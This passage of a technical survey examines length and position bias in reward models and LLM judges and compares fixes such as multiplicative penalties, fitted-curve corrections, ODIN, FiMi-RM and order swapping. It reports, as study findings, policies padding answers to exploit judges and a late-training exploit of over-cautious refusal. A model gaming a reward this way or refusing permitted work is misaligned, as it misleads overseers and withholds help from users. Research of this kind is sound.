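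An additive penalty removes the bias exactly only if λ equals the unearned score the judge gives for length. Suppose a judge adds 0.05 unearned points per 100 tokens. A penalty of 0.03 leaves 0.02, so the policy still gains by padding, but more slowly. A penalty of 0.08 rewards the policy with 0.03 points for every 100 tokens it cuts, including useful ones. No single λ suits every prompt. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that proposes search queries, notes that a short response may be concise or may be a guess at something popular, and a long one may be redundant or may contain a necessary step. It also warns against rewarding an exact length, because a model can fill the budget with repetition.

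A length threshold does not penalize padding below the limit, and it applies the same limit to easy and hard problems. Li and colleagues tested a 4,000-token limit on mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy barely changed on MATH500, a set of moderately difficult problems (86.5%, against 87.2% for ordinary GRPO), but fell from 41.0% to 32.5% on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

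Comparing each response with its own group avoids a fixed limit, but it can fail in the opposite direction. One published method charges correct answers according to how many standard deviations their length lies above the group's average. On an easy problem, the responses are all about equally long, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra tokens count as a large excess. With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 held at 41.3%, but on MATH500 it collapsed to 60.5%. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the policy wrote one garbled line and answered −2i. (The answer is −2 + 7i.)

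### Adding and multiplying

Let S be a length score between 0 and 1 that falls as a response gets longer. For their multiplicative method, called GR³, Li and colleagues use S = 1/(1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄). An additive scheme gives the reward R + λS, and a multiplicative one gives R·S. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves:

additive: (R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)

multiplicative: S̄(R − R̄) + R(S − S̄) − cov(R, S)

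Here R̄ and S̄ are group averages, and the covariance is the same for every response in the group. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward.

In the additive case, the length term has a fixed weight, whatever the quality of the response. If all the responses are equally good, R − R̄ is zero and the advantage becomes (S − S̄) divided by the standard deviation of S. The weight λ cancels out, so a tiny penalty favours short responses as strongly as a large one. With a verifier, this happens whenever every answer in the group is wrong. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong answers, and on hard problems the policy can learn to give up early.

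In the multiplicative case, R multiplies the length term. If every answer is wrong, every reward is zero, so the rewards don't favor any answer over another. If only some are wrong, the wrong ones earn no extra reward for being short.

Here is one group, with an average length of 400 tokens, under both schemes. With α = 1/3 and λ = 1, both schemes penalize a perfect response by the same amount.

| Response | Tokens | R | S | Advantage, no penalty | Additive | Multiplicative |
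|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.5 | 0.67 | +1.35 | +0.59 | +1.05 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.4 | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.96 | −1.69 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.92 | −0.96 | +0.26 | −0.68 |

Responses 3 and 4 are equally poor. Under the additive penalty, training reinforces response 4 just because it is short. Under the multiplicative penalty, training still discourages response 4, though less than the longer response 3, and response 1 remains the best of the four.

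To make up for the penalty, a response twice the average length needs a reward 25% higher than a response of average length under the multiplicative penalty above, or 0.15 points higher under the additive one. A difference of 0.15 points is a lot on a prompt where the best response earns 0.2.

Li and colleagues conclude that their multiplicative length control is weak while rewards are low and strengthens as they rise. This is only partly true under GRPO, which cancels any uniform change in the scale of a group's rewards. Four responses that all have R = 0.2 therefore get the same push towards brevity as four that all have R = 0.9, and the same as under an additive penalty. Multiplication does help protect a better response against a shorter but worse one in the same group, and it removes the length pressure from groups where every reward is zero.

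No value of α protects every good response. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the group's average reward is close to the average for the correct ones, so the longest correct answer falls below it and training discourages that answer. GR³ therefore protects only a typical case, using the largest α at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. It also drops groups in which every response gets the maximum reward. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) likewise warns that length penalties in the reward can reverse the direction in which training pushes a response, and that they change the advantages of unpenalized responses by shifting the group's average. In the paper's method, QGLAS, quality alone determines whether training reinforces a response, and length affects only how strongly.

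### What GR³ achieved

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics using a verifier instead of a judge, so the extra length comes from inefficient reasoning, not judge bias.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213 tokens) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
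| MATH500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |

On programming, GR³ was slightly less accurate than ordinary GRPO (41.6% against 42.4% on LiveCodeBench) but used about a third fewer tokens.

The preference-based experiments used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to train two Qwen3 chat models. Ordinary GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled its average response from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that corrects win rates for length, ordinary GRPO lowered the smaller policy's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1. The drop under ordinary GRPO suggests that much of that policy's apparent progress was padding.

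The penalty in these chat runs was very small, with α set to 0.00133 compared with 0.33 for mathematics. A response of twice the average length therefore needed a reward only about 0.1% higher to score as well as one of average length. The penalty probably still worked because the researchers compressed the reward model's scores into the range from 0 to 1, relative to a reference answer. Once the policy's responses are comfortably better than the reference, their rewards are all just below 1, and even a tiny length penalty can decide which response scores higher. This would also explain why responses under GR³ first grew longer during training and then shrank.

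When rewards are only 0 or 1, multiplying is the same as applying the penalty to correct answers only, since a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets S either way. Li and colleagues tried to extend the correct-only rule to chat by penalizing length only when the reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO, and the responses became shorter than the starting model's. They attribute this to the sudden drop in reward at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25, for example, improving a response from 0.49 to 0.51 would lower its reward to 0.26. But if the test used the same small α as the main chat runs, the drop was only about 0.001, so it may not be the whole explanation.

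### A penalty on a medical policy

Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to the run judged by gpt-4o-mini. They scored the policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, the set of medical questions that CHERRL also used.

| Policy | Score | Average characters | Share at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Trained, no penalty | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| Trained, with penalty | 0.314 | 1,815 | 0.2% |

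The penalty removed nine-tenths of the added length, and the score rose. But the evaluation cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so 43% of the unpenalised policy's answers may have lost their endings. The penalised policy may have scored higher only because its answers fitted within the limit.

Other results in the paper suggest that truncation greatly affected the scores. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a larger set of prompts, the unpenalised policy scored 0.339, and the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.208, well below the untrained model, to 0.322. Liu and colleagues report no score for the penalised policy under the longer limit. The gain of 0.018 is also about as large as the margin of error on 1,000 prompts, and gpt-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator. The experiment shows that a penalty can remove most of the padding, but it doesn't show that the penalty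 improves the answers.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed, shortened the answers just as much. The answers averaged 1,629 characters, with a score of 0.295. LoRA may work like a KL penalty.

### Shorter, surer and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. They subtracted λ · tokens/100 from the reward R and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds per setting. They used TriviaQA to test whether the policy could answer factual questions in its own words and to measure its confidence in each answer, and MMLU to test its knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

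| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. With the penalty, the policy's confidence also became a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. TriviaQA answers are only a few words long, so leaving out detail did not lower the policy's score.

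Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, since the penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour answers that sound sure. But the policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with 0.15 of the increase coming from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test whether the policy had come to rely more on the reward for confidence, so part of the damage could be overcorrection. The accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52, though that still lies below the interval for λ = 0.

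### Why the outcomes differ

| Policy | Starting length | Trained, no penalty | Trained, with penalty | Quality without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chat | 1,171 tokens | 2,343 | 1,178 | Arena-Hard: 90.6, 92.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, medicine | 1,610 characters | 3,869 | 1,815 | HealthBench: 0.296, 0.314 |
| Llama-7B, RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 | 72 | Win rate: 50%, 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 192 tokens | 204 | 170 | TriviaQA: 0.56, 0.41 |

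The amount of padding there was to remove may best explain why the results differ. In the first two rows, ordinary training had at least doubled response length, and the penalty brought it back to about its starting level. In the last row, training had added only 12 tokens, partly because responses were capped at 256, and the stronger penalty pushed length well below its starting level. The milder penalty, λ = 4, returned length to roughly its starting level and did no statistically clear harm. The RLCD policy fits this pattern less well, since it lost quality even though its responses were still longer than at the start. However, the annotators who scored it may favour long answers.

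The form of the penalty probably matters too. Li and colleagues found that additive penalties reduced the task reward at every weight they tested, and the penalty that hurt the Llama-3.2-3B policy was also additive. But nobody has tested both forms on that policy, and Liu and colleagues do not give the formula for their penalty. The judge alone cannot explain the contrast between the first and last rows, because both experiments used the same Skywork reward model.

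The studies also measured different things. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues checked whether their penalised policies sounded more certain. The chat and medical scores in the first two rows come from LLM evaluators, which might score a confident tone higher. GR³'s mathematics results are more reliable because answers are checked against a key, but a policy could become overconfident there too without its score falling.

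A length penalty can also leave the policy free to exploit something other than confidence. Miao and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, re-tested the penalty from *A Long Way to Go* on three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quality as judged by GPT-4 still declined late in training, and the remaining exploit was over-cautious refusal. Refusals are short, so a length penalty doesn't discourage them. The evidence for over-cautious refusal consists of examples, without a count of refusals in the unpenalised policies.

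## Can length be taken out of the reward itself?

Developers can correct the judge so that its scores no longer rise with length, instead of penalizing the policy for extra words. Some researchers subtract the part of a score that length predicts. Others retrain the reward model to rely less on length.

The main difficulty is that length partly indicates quality, so removing its influence entirely from the scores can also make the judge worse at recognising good answers.

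### Subtracting the expected score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a reward model's score as the sum of a corrected score and a length bias. They estimate the bias from a batch of responses that the model has already scored, so they don't need to retrain it. For any given length, they fit a line to the responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and read off the expected score. Repeating this for every length produces a curve, which they subtract:

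corrected margin = (r₁ − r₂) − (r̂(ℓ₁) − r̂(ℓ₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are their lengths, and r̂(ℓ) is the expected score at length ℓ.

Suppose a judge gives 3.1 to an answer of 1,500 characters and 2.6 to an answer of 500 characters. On average, it gives 2.4 to answers of about 1,500 characters and 1.5 to answers of about 500. The longer answer leads by 0.5, but the difference in length predicts a lead of 0.9. The corrected margin is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the shorter answer wins.

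This calculation treats the whole 0.9 as undeserved, because Huang and colleagues assume that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. If the longer answers in the batch were really better by 0.5, only 0.4 of the difference would be bias, and the longer answer should still win by 0.1. Huang and colleagues offer an adjustable constant that scales the subtraction, but a developer cannot set it from the scores alone and needs other evidence of how much of the preference for length is justified.

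They tested the correction on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of ranked answer pairs. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average, and the largest drop was about one point. The average strength of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. But they had fitted the curve to the same responses, so a correlation near zero was expected. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character left the correlation at 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so no single penalty suits them all.

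The same subtraction works for other countable features. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text raised accuracy by 1.86 points on average. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

### Verdicts at equal length

AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark behind many of the results below, uses a related correction. An LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

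probability of a win = σ(m + φ · tanh(Δℓ/s) + d)

Here m is the difference in general ability between the two models, and d is how the instruction's difficulty affects that difference. Δℓ is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the estimated effect of length. The tanh function makes each extra unit of length matter less as the length difference grows. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

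For example, suppose m + d is 0.2, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted chance of a win is σ(0.81), or 69%. At equal length it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling one model to answer either concisely or in detail. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). People favour long answers too, so agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the corrected verdicts are free of length bias.

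The regression can create a loophole. If a developer cut a model's answers short wherever the model was likely to lose, the regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of φ to prevent this.

They did not train a policy with the corrected verdicts. Huang and colleagues point out that the regression requires both the instruction and the identity of the model that wrote the answer, so it can't easily score new responses during training.

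### Learning length and quality separately

A reward model can also learn to separate length from quality during its own training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length. The two share the same network except for its last layer. Training combines two losses, which are quantities that it tries to make small:

ranking loss = −log σ((Q + L for the preferred answer) − (Q + L for the rejected answer))

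length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

The ranking loss trains the sum of the two outputs, Q and L, to predict which answer people preferred. The length loss pushes L to follow length closely and Q to be uncorrelated with length. After training, the developer discards L and uses Q as the reward.

Chen and colleagues trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, under many settings. Because LLM evaluators favour long answers, they compared the best evaluation score each method reached at each response length. Policies trained on Q scored higher at a given length than those trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short but lowered the evaluation score.

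Shen and colleagues used a similar division without telling either part what length is. Their method, a product of experts, trains a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a much smaller one of 560 million parameters, and multiplies their outputs:

combined output ∝ main model's output × small model's output

Random noise in the small model's input hides much of its meaning but not its length. The model also has a higher learning rate, which favours simple patterns.

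Suppose each model outputs the probability that the first answer is better. The first answer is longer, and the small model gives it a probability of 0.8. If people preferred the longer answer, the combined prediction is already right, and the main model has little left to learn. If they preferred the shorter answer, the main model has to give the shorter one a probability of 0.8 just to bring the combined prediction to 50%. The main model therefore learns mostly from cases that length doesn't explain. After training, the developer discards the small model.

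Ordinary PPO lengthened one policy's answers from 513 to 689 tokens, while training with the corrected reward lengthened them only to 586. Human raters preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one, giving it a score of 57% with ties counted as half a win. A policy trained on the small model alone averaged 684 tokens, so the small model had learned to favour length. But the main model kept much of its length preference. In three tests, its rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24 and from 0.18 to 0.14.

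Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, combined a fitted curve with retraining. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only a response's length. Its outputs r̂ should correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores r.
3. Retrain the reward model with the loss: ranking loss + |correlation of r with r̂|. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so the network can find any length pattern that remains.

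The measured reward rose almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A penalty proportional to length would therefore take too little from short answers or too much from long ones.

Retraining does not always remove much of the correlation. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the proposed method lowered it only from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest value among the methods compared.

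### Pairs that hold one thing fixed

Ordinary preference data do not separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, created pairs that separate the two by rewriting answers with GPT-4o-mini. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by replacing a correct detail.

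When a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, Kim and colleagues rewrite A at B's length and check whether the model's preference flips to B. They repeat this with several rewrites of both answers and call the pair length-biased if the preference flips in more than half of the comparisons. In a sample of 49,861 pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, 47% were length-biased by this test.

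For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer B to A′, and to prefer A to an equally long version of A with worse content. These labels do not come from people. The method assumes that a reward model judges content properly when two answers are equally long, so any error it makes at equal length goes into the new training data. Shortening an answer can also remove something useful, although they used a classifier to discard rewrites whose meaning had changed.

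The retrained reward model no longer preferred longer answers, but it was still a poor judge. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench. Guessing would score about 50% on both.

Training a policy on it nevertheless raised the length-controlled win rate against a larger model from 19.0% to 37.2%, and the policy's answers were about half as long as with the original reward model. Shorter answers alone don't explain the gain, because a policy trained with Kim and colleagues' own version of ODIN wrote slightly shorter answers and had a win rate of only 12.2%. The reward model may be better at comparing this policy's answers than at comparing those in the benchmarks.

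### Effects on trained policies

The table compares policies trained on a corrected judge with policies trained on the same or a comparable uncorrected judge. The win rates come from length-controlled AlpacaEval, but opponents differ between studies, so only the change within a row is meaningful. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Here, the judge chose the preferred response in each pair.

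| Correction | Policy and training | Change in length | Win rate, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve (Huang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, DPO | −22% | 41.8% → 51.4% |
| Fitted curve (Huang and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | −24% | 62.8% → 69.5% |
| FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −31% | 58.6% → 62.2% |
| ODIN (tested by Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −4% | 58.6% → 58.9% |
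| ODIN (tested by Kim and colleagues) | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | −50% | 19.0% → 12.2% |
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | −45% | 19.0% → 37.2% |

Most of the corrections improved the length-controlled win rate. The ordinary win rate also rose for the FiMi-RM policy, from 61.7% to 67.3%, and for the policy trained on rewritten pairs, from 28.5% to 32.6%. These gains are stronger evidence of a real improvement, because the evaluator tends to favour longer answers and these policies wrote shorter ones.

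A simple length penalty can achieve much of the same gain. In Huang and colleagues' first Llama run, a fixed penalty per character raised the win rate from 41.8% to 50.0%, while the fitted curve raised it to 51.4%. Across their four combinations of policy and reward model, the curve beat the penalty by 1.4 to 4.2 points. DPO also lowered the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and the correction recovered only part of the loss. In the Gemma run, the average fell from 63.7 before training to 58.9 with the original rewards and 60.8 with the corrected ones.

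ODIN's results differ greatly between studies. The two teams that re-tested it used different reward models, data and training algorithms, and neither repeated the original experiments' wide search over settings. In Kim and colleagues' test, the policy's win rate fell below the 17.0% it had before reinforcement learning. The quality score may have lost useful information along with length.

The DPO runs also put less pressure on the judge than reinforcement learning would, because the responses were written before training began and the policy could not try new exploits and be rewarded for them. The runs show that a corrected judge can label data better, but they don't test whether a policy would eventually learn to get around the correction.

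### When the longer answer is better

Even an ideal judge would give higher scores to longer answers on some prompts, so zero correlation between length and reward isn't always the right target. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which Bu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the correlation: balancing lengths in the training data and using a two-output reward model like ODIN. Both lowered overall accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues' own method adjusts the reward according to the prompt.

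Zhao and colleagues' results show the trade-off more closely. They divided their test pairs according to which answer was longer.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

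A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the last, so some loss in the third column is expected when a reward model relies less on length. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the policies improved, so FiMi-RM probably did not discard much useful information on this dataset. Zhao and colleagues accept that people may have good reasons to prefer detail, and that some users explicitly ask for it.

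A judge that overcorrects for length and starts to favour short answers might also reward sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after accounting for the model and the post. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the team's length-penalty experiment.

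### A re-test of the fitted curve

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models, four of them recent. They used best-of-n, with a small Llama model generating 64 responses to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the curve on one part of each set and tested it on another.

Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt. Among those responses on AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length rose slightly after the correction, from 0.103 to 0.116. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, it fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The first two columns of figures below give the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval. The third gives the corrected reward model's length-controlled win rate against its uncorrected version, so 50%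 means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

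All three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, and the AllenAI model's existing preference for shorter answers grew. Quality, measured by win rate, rose slightly in two cases, fell slightly in two and did not clearly change in one. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices fell by 3.6 points.

A pooled correlation can disappear while the within-prompt correlations persist because different prompts call for answers of different lengths and receive different average scores. Here is a judge that ignores length completely when it compares answers to the same prompt:

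| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score | Expected score at this length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Simple question | 300 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Open question | 500 | 3 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| Open question | 700 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

Answers to the open question are longer and also score higher, so a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.4 per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line from the scores brings the pooled correlation between length and score to exactly zero. But the judge originally scored the two answers to each question equally, and the shorter one now leads by 0.8, so the correction has created a bias toward shorter answers. GRPO would reinforce this bias because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

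The opposite can happen if longer answers tend to score lower. Hard mathematics problems, for instance, might produce long solutions that are often wrong. The pooled curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would add points for length. This could explain why, on GSM8K, all five corrected reward models gave higher scores to longer solutions, and the four recent ones had stronger length correlations than before correction.

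One remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve. In the example above, the fitted slope would then be zero and the scores would not change. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of centred correction.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) introduces a method that compares the numbers in the reward model's last layer when it reads long and short responses to the same prompt. The average difference gives a direction associated with length, which the method removes before the model computes a score. On AlpacaEval, this brought the within-prompt correlation between score and length closer to zero for all five reward models. The win rate was between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of them, but only 46.2% for the AllenAI model. That model had favoured slightly shorter answers to begin with, so there was no preference for long ones to remove. On another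 benchmark, the method increased the AllenAI model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

The re-test doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' results with trained policies. Huang's team chose reward models with a strong length bias, so even a rough correction could help. The developers of the newer reward models had already reduced that bias, so a correction could help less and was more likely to go too far. Lamparth and colleagues also used the same curve setting for every reward model, and most changes in win rate were under two points.

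ODIN and FiMi-RM may share the weakness of the pooled curve, because both measure the correlation with length across training batches that mix many prompts. But their ranking losses compare answers to the same prompt, which should reduce the problem. The re-test did not include either method.

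## What does swapping the order of answers fix?

Many judges compare two answers instead of scoring one, and some have a position bias, meaning they favour whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. The developer can counter this bias without changing the judge. The judge compares the same answers twice, once in each order, and the developer combines the results.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines a judge as free of position bias if P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a), where P(a, b) is the probability that the judge prefers a when a comes first and b second. For example, a judge that prefers answer a 70% of the time when a comes first should prefer answer b 30% of the time when b comes first. If it prefers b 60% of the time instead, it favours the first slot.

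### How large is the bias?

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper science articles. Each summary was about a tenth of its article's length, and the judges had to name a winner. Swapping the order of the two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

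In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the accuracy of a judge called RRM-7B on PPE-IFEval, a test of judging whether answers follow instructions. The judge was right 75.8% of the time with the pairs in one order and 29.6% of the time with every pair reversed.

Yet Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, compared nine debiasing strategies and concluded that position bias is now negligible. On a scale from −1 to 1, position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges tested. Style bias, a preference for markdown over plain prose with the same content, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76.

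These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers, allowed it to call a tie, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the first slot from the share for the second. A judge that notices the answers are identical scores zero, even if it would fall back on position when two different answers are about equally good. Zarei and colleagues used different summaries, allowed no ties in this test, and counted flips in both directions. Soumik's judges were also sensitive to order on ordinary answers. Soumik turned every verdict that changed with the order into a tie. On one benchmark, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were then ties, although these included some pairs it had called equal both times.

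The accuracy gap between two fixed orders, which *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also uses as its measure, depends on where the benchmark puts the better answers. If half come first and half second, a preference for the first slot helps as often as it hurts, so the gap is near zero. RRM-7B's two accuracies average 52.7%, so apart from its preference for a slot, it was barely better than a coin toss on this test. Swapping the answers can reveal that a judge is this weak, but it can't make it a good judge.

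### Why judging both orders works

Suppose the judge gives a margin, which is positive when it favours the answer in the first slot. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between a and b, and let c be a constant bonus for the first slot:

margin with a first = Δ + c

margin with b first = −Δ + c

Half the difference between the two margins, Δ, is the judge's preference with the position bias removed, and half their sum, c, is the bias itself. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) applied this split to an evaluator that had appeared to be 94.9% accurate in a test where the preferred reply always came first. On average, c was 1.5 times as large as Δ, and in 75.8% of pairs the evaluator chose whichever reply came first.

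Swapping cancels the position bonus even if it varies from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair. This matters because the same judge can favour different positions under different prompt layouts. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. A fixed correction estimated with one layout would have made the bias worse with the other, while swapping works with either.

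### Where the cancellation fails

The derivation needs margins, but many judges only name a winner. Here are four responses to one prompt, each compared with the same reference answer by a judge that adds 0.2 for the first slot:

| Response | True margin over the reference | Margin and verdict when first | Margin and verdict when second | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.1, loses | −0.5, loses | 0 |
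| 2 | −0.1 | +0.1, wins | −0.3, loses | ½ |
| 3 | +0.1 | +0.3, wins | −0.1, loses | ½ |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.5, wins | +0.1, wins | 1 |

Averaging the margins would recover the true margins exactly. Averaging the verdicts ranks responses 1 and 4 correctly but can't separate 2 from 3, because any true difference smaller than the bonus is lost. With a bonus of 0.4, all four responses would win when first and lose when second, so every average would be ½ and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

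Letting judges call a tie did not reliably make them more consistent in tests by Zarei and colleagues. With that option, the two orders disagreed more often in six of eight combinations of judge and layout, counting a tie in only one order as a disagreement. DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. Still, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge finds two answers equal, because a 60–40 split is compatible with any rate of ties short of 100%.

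The judges were more consistent across the two orders when they also judged each criterion separately and wrote an analysis of the summaries before deciding. Adding the analysis and the tie option to per-criterion judging cut disagreement between orders by 44–65%. But much of the consistency came from ties. Both orders gave a tie in 51–67% of comparisons, and the same summary won in both orders in only 9–29%. The ties may be warranted, since the summaries were very similar, but a policy learns little from them. The study also had no human labels, so it can't show whether the more consistent verdicts were more often right.

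When a judge gives a probability for each answer, averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not remove position bias exactly, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*. Suppose that without position bias, a judge would prefer answer A with 88% probability, which is log-odds of 2, and that the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The judge then gives A 98% when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. The average is 74%, so A is still correctly preferred, but by less than the unbiased 88%. Averaging the log-odds, 4 and 0, gives the unbiased value of 2.

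Swapping doesn't fully cancel a position bonus that depends on which answer is in the slot. Suppose the first slot adds 0.3 to a long answer but only 0.1 to a short one. Swapping then gives Δ + (0.3 − 0.1)/2, so the long answer keeps an unearned advantage of 0.1. The policy can exploit this remaining length bias.

### Four procedures and what they cost

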